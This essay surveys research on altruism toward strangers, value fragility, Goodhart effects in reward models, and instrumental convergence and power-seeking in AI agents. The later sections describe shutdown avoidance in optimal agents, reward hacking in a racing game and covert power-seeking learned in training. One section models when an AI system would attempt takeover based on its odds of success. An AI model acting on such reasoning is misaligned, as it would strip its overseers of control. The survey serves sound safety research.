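Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, tested whether people would suffer more for closer relatives. Participants held a sitting position against a wall, without a seat, for as long as they could bear it. In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40p for every 20 seconds. On different days the money went to the student, a parent or sibling, a relative such as an aunt or grandparent, or a cousin. Students held the position longest for themselves, less long for a parent or sibling, and less long again for relatives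 such as aunts or grandparents. Times for that last group and for cousins did not detectably differ. In further experiments, which included Zulu participants in South Africa, people again accepted more pain for closer relatives.

These results support the order that Hamilton's rule predicts, but they can't confirm that a sibling's weight is one half or a cousin's one eighth. A student should stop when another second of pain is worse than w times the value of the extra 2p. The pain rises sharply after about 100 seconds, so a large fall in w might shorten the time only slightly. The researchers report that times did not fall linearly with relatedness.

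People can give strangers much more weight when the choice is about who gets hurt than when it is about money. *Social discounting of pain* describes several experiments in which participants accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never deal with again. Some paid more to relieve another participant's pain than to relieve similar pain of their own. The weight on a stranger's pain can therefore be one or more, even in people who might keep three quarters of a cash windfall. An agent that gives strangers very little may still be unwilling to hurt them. It is unclear whether the same reluctance would cover losses such as land or income, which an agent can cause without seeing anyone in pain.

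### Strangers against one's own group

In the experiments above, people mostly weigh themselves against someone else. But Bob and Sally's dispute over the last school place was between two children, and a parent who would give up a lot of comfort for either child could still favour their own. Benjamin Enke and his colleagues measure this partiality directly by giving participants choices that don't affect their own payoff. They call the tendency to treat strangers and members of one's own groups alike "moral universalism".

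For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries, which together hold 85% of the world's population. Interviewers asked each person to imagine having earned $1,000, or a comparable amount in local money, and having to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was a family member, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background, and each respondent answered for two of these five. In a last question, respondents divided the money between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

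About 26% of respondents divided the money equally every time, while 17% gave the stranger no more than a fifth across the situations. The average share for strangers ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. People favoured their families much more strongly than others of their own religion or ethnic group. They also favoured compatriots over foreigners relatively strongly, which bears on Parfit's complaint about governments that put their own citizens first.

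Since the two recipients are equally well off, how someone divides the money depends on the ratio of the two concern weights. With logarithmic utility, a 26:74 split means the stranger has about 35% of the favoured person's weight, and a 46:54 split means 85%. With s = 2, the figures would be 12% and 73%. These estimates are rough because each country's average combines many people and several kinds of group, but they are far above the near-zero weight on strangers that kinship theory alone would suggest.

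The survey design doesn't measure how much people would keep for themselves. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene stress in *How to properly measure moral universalism* that the questions hold the total amount of altruism fixed and measure only how evenly people spread it. Suppose one woman gives herself a weight of 1, her sister 0.8 and a stranger 0.2, while another gives herself 1 and the other two 0.01 each. The second woman is a perfect universalist and the first is strongly partial. But if each divided 100 units among the three of them, with logarithmic utility, the first would give the stranger 10 units and the second about 1. A powerful agent that is impartial between others but selfish can therefore be much worse for people outside its group than one that is altruistic but partial.

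Another problem is that an equal split is an easy answer to give a stranger on the telephone. Cappelen and colleagues found that their measure correlated with whether people reported having recently helped a stranger, both among individuals and among countries. This is some reassurance, although people can exaggerate their generosity on both questions. Universalists in rich Western countries are also more likely to support immigration and help for the poor abroad, but universalism explains very little about people's politics in low- and middle-income countries.

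Universalism varies with upbringing and circumstances. In almost all countries, women and younger people are more universalist. Countries with historically tight kinship networks are less so. Cappelen and colleagues also found that people with more experience of democracy were more universalist, both when comparing age groups within a country and when comparing migrants from different countries living in the same one. The evidence does not prove that democracy was the cause, but the variation makes it unlikely that biology fixes how much weight people give to strangers.

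Some of the differences contradict common assumptions about who cares about outsiders. Richer countries are slightly less universalist on average. In Western Europe, the United States and Australia, educated people in cities are more universalist than their compatriots, but in the rest of the sample they are less so. Powerful people everywhere tend to be educated and live in cities, so a national average may be a poor guide to how a country's elite would treat everyone else.

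### Whether powerful agents would give the same weight

People give less when nobody can see what they do. Andreoni and Miller mention two dictator experiments with a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Average giving was 9.2% in one and 15% in the other, compared with 23% in their own experiment. People give more when the recipient isn't anonymous. In an experiment by the economists Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey, dictators who could identify the recipients and learn something about them gave 52% on average. A powerful agent will never meet most of the people it affects and may be able to hide what it does to them, so the double-blind figures are probably the better guide to its behaviour, though not to that of a ruler whose decisions are public.

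Dictator games also usually allow people only to give. If the dictator can also take some of the other person's money, leaving it alone already feels like a kindness. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis of these experiments, reported that an option to take had no statistically significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the evidence and found Engel's other results robust, but found that people gave significantly less when they could take. This matters here because the power to take endangered Family B in the division model. Someone who gives away a quarter of a windfall might have given nothing and taken a little if taking had been allowed.

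Hypothetical money seems to be a smaller problem. *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* reports no significant difference between real and hypothetical rewards in how fast concern fell with social distance. That doesn't prove there is no difference, and experimenters can only afford to make the comparison with small rewards. Small sums also limit what experiments can show about the effect of larger stakes. Andreoni and Miller's students gave 24.5% of $6, 16.9% of $8 and 23% of $10, which shows no clear trend, but it would be unsafe to extrapolate from $10 to the wealth of a country.

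Power itself may also change how much people care about others. The dictator in a laboratory game has complete control over one small sum for a few minutes, then goes back to being a student whom other people can praise, blame or refuse to deal with. This resembles a single decision by a powerful person more than it resembles years of getting one's way. The negative link between national income and universalism comes from comparing countries, so it can't show what happens to a person who becomes rich. To separate the effect of power from the fact that certain people seek it, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they gained it. The experiments and surveys described here don't do this, so anyone who applies their estimates to powerful agents is assuming that power leaves concern for others unchanged.

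### Are people mostly selfish?

Writers on AI disagree about how to describe human concern for others. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, regards people as mostly selfish beyond their family and friends. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, stresses that people care about others intrinsically, not as a means to something else.

The evidence is against the strongest version of Barnett's view. Some people give money away under double-blind conditions, when they can't expect gratitude or a better reputation, and some accept pain to spare a stranger. Byrnes's claim about intrinsic care fits these results better, but it explains why people care, not how much, and is compatible with their caring very little. Nearly half of Andreoni and Miller's students were selfish or close to it, and people who give away 23% of a windfall in a laboratory rarely give strangers the same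 share of their salaries. Barnett's view is a reasonable description of how most people spend their money.

How much the disagreement matters for other people depends on whether a powerful person's own wants reach a limit. If they do, then in the division model any concern for strangers is enough for them to receive the surplus. The experiments give some evidence about how much weight people give to others, but very little about whether people who already have enormous wealth or power keep wanting more for themselves.

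## How strong optimisation separates values that usually agree

A concern weight describes how an agent would divide something everyone wants, such as money. But a powerful agent also chooses what to do with its resources, and other people may find the result worthless even if the agent isn't selfish. Two agents might agree about almost every decision either has faced and still disagree about the best possible world.

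### Value fragility

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shaped it. He imagined minds that lacked just one human value. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not their connection with anything real, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries in a universe with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this is possible. He thought that more than one such loss would be fatal, but not every one. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among the qualities whose individual loss would destroy most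 of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argues that most agents, however intelligent, would explore only while exploring was likely to turn up something better, then stick with the best option they had found. People get bored and want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution.

The general claim behind these examples, called value fragility, is that strongly optimising a slightly wrong utility function yields an outcome with almost no value by the right one. This claim is not specific to machines. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on how human moral systems diverge in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, since they built their theories to fit these familiar cases. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill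 the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality would have us sing praises for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the moral rules would make us all libertarians. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split and end on opposite sides of the map.

### A model of selection

Suppose A chooses one of n options. Measure how much A and B each value an option in standard deviations from the average option, and suppose that the two utilities are jointly normal with correlation r. B's utility is then

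U_B = r·U_A + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z is the part of B's utility that has nothing to do with A's, and averages zero. A picks the option with the highest U_A. Because Z is unrelated to U_A, it still averages zero among the options A might pick, so B's expected utility is r times A's.

The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.86 above it. Choosing the best of 1,000 or of a million is about 10 or 20 bits of optimisation in Yudkowsky's measure. If B had chosen, B would have got those same gains in standard deviations, so B's shortfall is 1 − r times as much.

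| Correlation | B's result, n = 1,000 | Shortfall | B's result, n = 1,000,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.24 | 0 | 4.86 |
| −0.2 | −0.65 | 3.89 | −0.97 | 5.83 |

When r is 0.5, more power for A is good for B. B's expected result rises from 1.62 to 2.43, and the chance that B does worse than the average option falls from about 3% to 0.3%. B's expected shortfall also grows, because its expected result is always half of what it could have had. When r is negative, more power for A makes B worse off.

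These comparisons assume that B would have had the average option without A. If B would instead have been at 2, an A with r = 0.5 harms B when A has 1,000 options and helps B when A has a million, with the change at about 18,000. This threshold is like the growth that Family A had to produce before Family B broke even.

In this model, strong selection is not enough to ruin B. With r = 0.99 and a million options, B's shortfall is only 0.05. The case for value fragility therefore depends on how the model could be wrong.

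### Heavy-tailed differences

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an agent whose utility is the sum of two independent parts, V and X. Here, V is B's utility and X is everything else A cares about. The effect of strong selection on B depends on how often V and X each take extreme values.

Suppose V and X are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and A wants a total of at least 6. A could reach this with an option where V and X are both at least 3, or with one where X is at least 6 and V is at or above average. About one option in 550,000 is of the first kind, and about one in two billion is of the second. A will therefore usually end up with an option that is also very good for B.

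Now suppose X has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Let the chance that X exceeds x be 1/x³ for any x above 1, and suppose A wants a total of at least 20. About one option in 16,000 has X at least 20 and V at or above average. Only one in 3.6 million has X at least 17 and V at least 3, so almost every option that meets A's target does so because of X alone.

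If A picks at random among all the options that reach some threshold, B's expected utility in this example is as follows:

| A's threshold | Options that reach it | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 90 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 |

Across all options, A's utility and B's have a correlation of 0.76, higher than any in the previous table. If the two utilities were jointly normal with that correlation, an option from the top millionth of A's ranking would be worth about 3.7 to B instead of 0.03. A high correlation between two agents' values can therefore be almost useless for predicting how strong optimisation by one would affect the other.

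Kwa and colleagues proved that B's expected utility falls all the way back to that of an average option as the threshold rises, provided that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For a high enough threshold, the sum of two draws is twice as likely to exceed it as one draw, because one extreme draw is enough and there are two chances to get it;
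- V has a much thinner tail than X, so that tᵖ·Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If instead X has a very thin tail, so that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero, and V has no upper limit, B's expected utility grows without limit. Heavy tails can also help B, because if V has a heavy tail and X a thin one, the options that A likes best are mostly extremely good for B.

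Kwa and colleagues studied how companies train language models. A company first builds a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. It usually adds a KL penalty for behaving differently from the original model, in the hope that the reward model is reliable near familiar behaviour. This can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the trained model gives an answer with a reward above t in a fraction c/t of cases. This raises the average reward by about c however large t is, but the penalty approaches zero as t grows because the model departs from its usual behaviour so rarely.

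To see whether reward models have heavy tails, researchers scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts with two open models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, and a deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found only small gains. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small reward models. Light tails also guarantee a good result only if the errors are independent of what people want, and the researchers say that in practice they don't seem to be.

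### Correlations that hold only for familiar options

Extremal Goodhart occurs when two measures that usually correlate stop doing so at extreme values of one of them. It doesn't require heavy tails. Suppose A's and B's utilities have a correlation of 0.5 across 1,000 familiar options and zero across 999,000 unfamiliar ones. If A can reach only the familiar options, its favourite gives B an average utility of 1.62. If A can reach all million, its favourite will almost always be an unfamiliar one, so B's expected utility is about zero. B therefore loses everything it had gained from A's choices when A becomes more powerful, and could not have predicted this by watching A when it was weaker.

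Kwa and colleagues mention a small-scale case in which an AI system learned to play a racing game by maximising a misspecified reward. It got a high score without finishing the course. In ordinary play, a high score presumably goes with finishing, but the system was not limited to ordinary play.

Carlsmith calls this the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility, but he thinks it is incomplete because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The example assumed a correlation of zero for unfamiliar options. If it were 0.4, B would get about 1.94, and A's extra power would still help B.

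### What an average outcome would be like

Either heavy tails or unfamiliar options can leave B no better off than an average option would. This may be tolerable if A is a mayor choosing between road plans. But a sufficiently powerful agent chooses between all the ways of arranging the matter and energy within its reach, and nearly all of these contain no people, food, houses or music. The present is far better for B than an average arrangement because evolution has selected for bodies that work, and people have later selected for things they want.

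An agent that leaves B with an average arrangement of matter kills B and everyone B loves, even without wanting to hurt them. Yudkowsky similarly writes that valuable things appear only because something that values them acts to create them.

How bad this is also depends on B's values. Dead matter doesn't suffer, so negative utilitarians might consider an average arrangement close to ideal.

### Objectives that leave something out

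If the things A values compete for resources with things it ignores, A can leave B far worse off than an average outcome would. Suppose a valley has 100 hectares, of which 30 are farmland and 70 are forest. B's utility is log(farmland) + log(forest), and A cares only about farmland. B's utility rises and falls with the product of the two areas, which starts at 2,100. A helps B at first, because clearing 20 hectares of forest raises the product to 2,500. At 70 hectares of farmland B is back where it started, and at 99 hectares the product is only 99. As A clears the last of the forest, B's utility falls without limit.

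The AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, resources are limited, and an agent's objective leaves out at least one of those features. Under certain conditions, pursuing that objective far enough makes the person's utility arbitrarily low. Kwa and colleagues cite this proof as one reason to expect trouble from extreme optimisation.

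Leaving a feature out is much worse than giving it slightly the wrong weight. If A gave forest nine tenths of the weight it gave farmland, it would stop at 52.6 hectares of farmland. The product would then be 2,493, which is very close to B's ideal. Even if A gave forest only a tenth of farmland's weight, it would keep 9 hectares of forest.

### How small a small difference has to be

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replies that Yudkowsky's examples set one component of human values to zero, which is an odd kind of small difference. A portrait without a nose doesn't look much like a face, but it would be strange to conclude that faces are fragile. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but machine-learning systems trained on photographs of faces almost never do. She expects a system that learned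 human values from plenty of data to make similarly mild errors. She asks what a slight but catastrophic difference would look like, and whether valuing satisfaction a little more relative to joy would really ruin the future.

She also argues that different people's values, even after reflection, probably occupy a region rather than a single point. A future controlled by an AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse for you, in expectation, than one controlled by other people. This is reassuring only if you would be fairly happy with other people's ideal worlds, which depends on how far human values would converge.

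Yudkowsky has made a broader claim than his examples support. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you began to mutate an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. This would answer Grace if it were true, but Yudkowsky asserts it without specifying the mutations, and the valley shows that some changes do very little damage.

A better reply to her analogy is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent that maximised "faceness" would look for whatever image scored highest on a face detector. Images that strongly activate a neural network are often full of noise and strange patterns that no person would call a face. A system might therefore understand ordinary cases very well and still go badly wrong when it looks for the best possible one.

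A simple inequality shows what sort of closeness B needs. Suppose that A's and B's utilities, on a common scale, never differ by more than ε for any option. Let a be A's favourite option and b be B's. Then

U_B(a) ≥ U_A(a) − ε ≥ U_A(b) − ε ≥ U_B(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step holds because A likes a at least as much as b. B's shortfall is therefore at most 2ε, however powerful A is. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom breaks the limit, since most people would consider its top-ranked future nearly worthless. A system that learned values from examples might also break it where it had no examples, even if its errors on all ordinary cases were tiny.

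Grace's objection refutes the claim that any small error is fatal, but it doesn't show that learned values would be safe to maximise. Her defenders can answer that nobody has to build a maximiser, and that a system could instead look for good outcomes close to typical ones. A KL penalty is meant to do this. The penalty also limits how much better than typical the results can be, so anyone who wants a radically better world has a reason to weaken it.

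### Whether the optimisation has to be extreme

Carlsmith separates value fragility from the claim that people with slightly different psychologies would still disagree after reflection. Either could be true without the other. Small differences in final values might be disastrous even if everyone would reach the same values after reflection, or people might disagree forever without losing much.

Carlsmith also asks how much the argument for fragility depends on optimisation being extreme. People often illustrate fragility with an AI system that wants to make paperclips. Even a half-hearted paperclip maker would produce very little that anyone else wants, because its goal is very different from human values. When values are similar, mild optimisation tends to lead to similar actions. For example, someone who wants to raise average welfare and someone who wants to raise total welfare can both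 support a vaccine. But if they could design the population of a galaxy, the first might choose a few ecstatic people and the second an immense number of moderately happy ones. Carlsmith concludes that optimisation must be somewhat extreme before similar values lead to such different choices, though nobody has worked out how extreme it must be for which differences in values.

A powerful agent might not optimise that hard. It might get 99% of its possible utility from a small amount of resources. It might refuse to do certain things whatever the result, as many people do. Researchers have also looked for ways to build AI systems that pursue goals only mildly. Carlsmith finds mild optimisation puzzling as an ideal, because a less optimised outcome is worse by the agent's own standards, unless the agent is unsure what it ought to value.

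### Whether several powers are safer than one

Many people feel that a future with several powerful agents would be less fragile than one with a single ruler, even if none of the agents shared their exact values. Carlsmith would like a good argument for this but hasn't found one. If the agents divided the universe and each optimised its own part, one might fill its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, and B would be no better off. If they bargained and acted as one agent, B would face a single optimiser again. Rivals might keep each other from reaching the extremes, but Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, because each would still choose the best option left to it.

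In the selection model, having several agents instead of one could help B. Suppose ten agents each have a correlation of 0.5 with B and with each other, and they agree to choose the option with the highest total of their utilities. Their individual differences partly cancel out, so the total has a correlation of 0.67 with B's utility. With a million options, B's expected utility is 3.28, compared with 2.43 under any one of the agents. B gains this only if the agents bargain instead of splitting up the universe, and if B shares some of what they have in common. If each agent's utility has zero correlation with B's, so does the total, and having more agents doesn't help B.

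### Fragility as a reason to seize power

If value is fragile, A and B have equal reason to fear each other's ideal worlds. Carlsmith thinks this matters most when taking power is risky. If an AI system could take over the world easily, by a route it found acceptable, it might do so for a small gain even if a world run by humans would give it 99% of what it wanted. Fragility would then not affect whether the AI takes over, but it would greatly affect what happens afterwards.

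Suppose instead that the attempt may fail. Let the system's utility be 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails and s if it never tries. Leaving aside any reluctance about the means, it gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than s. For example, it needs a chance of more than 99% if the world humans would make is worth 0.99 to it, but only more than 10% if that world is worth 0.1.

The humans can make the same calculation about the system, and two human groups can make it about each other. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to share power would help, because they raise s for both sides. Such a commitment has to cover whatever each side needs to get what it values, and two agents that don't disagree about values can still need the same land and energy.

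## How agents with unrelated goals come into conflict over resources

Suppose A wants to build observatories and B wants to plant orchards. Neither objects to the other's project, and we can't infer how much one likes an outcome from how much the other does. But both projects need land. If there are only 100 hectares, and each agent values every hectare equally, the correlation between their utilities across the possible divisions is −1. In the selection model, a negative correlation meant that more power for A made B worse off. Here scarcity produces that correlation even though the goals are unrelated.

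If A had a use for only 30 hectares and B for only 40, there would be enough for both. They might still come into conflict if B could stop A from building, because A would then have a reason to restrict what B could do, even if A wanted nothing B owned.

Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that some means, such as resources, survival and freedom of action, help with almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attributes the thesis to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stay in working order.

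### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into mathematics. They define an agent's POWER in some state of the world as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s, then

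POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With k states, its POWER is k/(k + 1). The second option adds about 0.17 and the hundredth only about 0.0001, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid a dead end but little reason to fight for one more option when it already has many.

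This can change completely with other goals. If each goal gives a reward of 1 to a single state out of N and nothing to the rest, an agent with k options has a POWER of k/N, so every extra option is worth the same. How hard an agent competes for options, as for money, depends on how the value of each extra unit changes as the agent gets more.

### What the theorems show

Turner and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on a particular choice of goals. They took any reward function and considered every way of reassigning its rewards among states. Suppose an agent must choose between a left door with one room behind it and a right door with two, then stay in one room for ever. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three rooms, and in four of them the best room is behind the right door. With 99 rooms on the right, the right door would be best in 99% of cases.

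They proved that if the right side contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left, at least as many of these reassignments favour going right as favour going left. By a similar theorem, the side with more options usually gives more POWER. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is better than dying immediately for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

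The theorems concern agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli extended the analysis in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* to other kinds of decision-making, including choices that an agent learns from experience. Because POWER is an average over goals, an action can raise it and still be worse for most of them. If an action gains 10 for one goal in ten and loses 0.5 for each of the others, it raises the average by 0.55, but agents with any of the other nine goals would avoid it.

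None of this involves a second agent. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

### Two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo investigated this kind of conflict in a series of posts that ended with *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They simulated an agent H, which represents a human, and an agent A, which represents a powerful AI system, on a 3×3 grid. The agents can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent's reward for each joint state is a random number between 0 and 1.

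H learns first, treating A as part of nature. It finds the best policy for its reward function while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policy and let A find the best policy against it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate each agent's POWER, which is how well it does on average from each joint state. A's POWER reflects the best it can do against H's frozen policy, and H's reflects how well that policy does once A is optimising too. They then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states.

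When the agents always had identical rewards, the correlation was necessarily 1, because both received the same reward at the same moment. H had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and A was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), so it did better when A, the stronger optimiser, had more freedom to act for both of them.

When the rewards were independent, the correlation was about −0.5. H now did best in the centre with A in a corner, while A's POWER hardly depended on where H stood. The agents couldn't block each other, and there was nothing on the grid to use up. A affected H only because H's reward depended on both positions, so whenever A moved, H faced a new set of rewards.

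Harris and Suo call this result instrumental misalignment by default. The correlation only compares joint states with one another, so it doesn't show that A harmed H. If A's presence had raised H's POWER by the same amount in all 81 states, the correlation would still have been −0.5.

### Why 0.2 is not a general threshold

Harris and Suo also asked how similar the agents' rewards had to be for the conflict to disappear. They gave the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, which makes β the correlation between the rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when β was about 0.2.

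That number depends on how they mixed the two cases. With their method, an agent's POWER in each state is

β × (POWER with identical rewards) + (1 − β) × (POWER with independent rewards),

so the crossing point depends on how both quantities happen to vary across this particular grid. No A in the mixture has goals that are partly like H's. At β = 0.2, one A in five is a perfect ally and the other four have unrelated goals. The threshold therefore describes an H that doesn't know which kind of A it will meet. If every A's goals were slightly similar to H's, the same reward correlation could give a different result. A reward correlation would also be a poor safety target in general, since it can be high even if A's favourite state is one of H's worst.

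### A larger world with physical contact

In the last post, Harris and Suo moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states, and kept their rewards independent. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). They also added a rule that the agents could not share a cell, which left 930 joint states. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
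|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both lost POWER when they were next to each other, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart. In one pair of states, H's POWER was 0.680 with A beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction. Once the agents could obstruct each other, these figures became 0.640 and 0.651, so H had more POWER with A at the junction.

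The rule made the conflict worse when agents were far-sighted. A had the most POWER in states where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and H had relatively little there. This option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo. An agent that hardly values the future gains little from spending several moves to trap another agent.

All four correlations are negative, but one change to the rules moved them in opposite directions depending on how far ahead the agents looked. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as a set of examples rather than a systematic study.

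### How far this applies to people

H cannot adapt. It keeps following a policy it learned when A moved at random, and A knows that policy exactly. A person caught in a dead end, by contrast, would take another route next time. The simulation is therefore a reasonable model of an agent that learns far faster than everyone around it, but a poor model of a company whose rivals, customers and regulators can respond to what it does. H also can't threaten A or trade with it, though trade can sometimes benefit both sides.

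Human goals aren't random either, which can reduce conflict or increase it. Most people want clean air and working hospitals, so their goals overlap more than independent rewards do. But agent-relative values can conflict more than independent rewards, as Bob's and Sally's did over the last school place.

The simulation may understate conflict because A has all the information it needs about H. Two people who want exactly the same house built might each stockpile materials and hire guards if neither is sure what the other wants.

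The simulations are good evidence that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict without malice, even when no resource is scarce, but they are not a reliable guide to how common or severe such conflict is between people.

### Criticism of instrumental convergence

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would do if its desires were selected at random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. These results support part of the instrumental convergence thesis, but the biases may be slight and can conflict. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

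A bias towards keeping options open might even count against taking over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Whether this matters to an agent depends on what it wants. An agent that enjoys chess would be worse off with nobody left to play, but one that only wants land for observatories may not be.

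One objection to Gallow is that real agents value similar worlds similarly, whereas he lets the value of each world vary independently. He answers such objections by saying that he chose the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who thinks most desires favour seeking power should say which distribution they have in mind. That demand is fair, and it applies equally to Turner and colleagues' claims about most reward functions.

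Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the division model, instrumental convergence explains why A would find B's land useful, but it doesn't establish that A would take it.

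He also rejects the method of counting reassigned rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, far more reassignments would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

Thorstad makes a related point with an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could solve the shutdown problem by telling their systems about Dreamland. Thorstad is inclined to think that a sensible agent would more likely regard all those states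 as much the same. But in that case, having more states available outside shutdown than within it was never a good reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good ones, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A stronger reply concerns how AI systems acquire their goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that seeking power often produces useful results, which trainers reward, and that punishing it when they notice it may teach a system to do it covertly. Dreamland also doesn't resolve the original conflict over land, because adding more places to count sheep doesn't help anyone build an observatory.

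In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the thesis contains an element of truth but may predict little, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a fishing licence and a mining licence are useful to different people. He thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense, because control over nearly everything includes both licences. Thorstad's bank example still applies to these agents, since an agent that could take everything might not be willing to.

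### An agent that increases other people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving an AI system the goal of increasing people's power. The system, which they call a robot, makes no attempt to find out what anyone actually wants, because people's preferences change and can't be reliably inferred from behaviour. Instead, it considers many goals a person might have and estimates V(g), the chance that the person would achieve goal g if they had it. The person's power, in bits, is

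W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham set ζ at 2 in their experiment, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

To combine different people's power, the robot converts each person's bits back into an effective number of options, X = 2ᵂ, and tries to keep the sum of 1/X low. This is the s = 2 curve from the division model, with options in place of money. Reducing someone from two options to one raises the sum by 1/2. No gain to one other person who already has at least two options can make up for that, because even unlimited options would lower the sum by at most 1/2. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly for this protection, but gains to several people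 can still outweigh one person's loss. If the robot could raise two people from two options to ten each by reducing a third from two to one, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, and the robot would prefer the change.

A test of the idea used a small simulated world where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot had no information about which square that was, except that it could be any open one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can help someone without knowing their goal, but the test involved only one person, so it couldn't show how the robot would handle conflicts between people.

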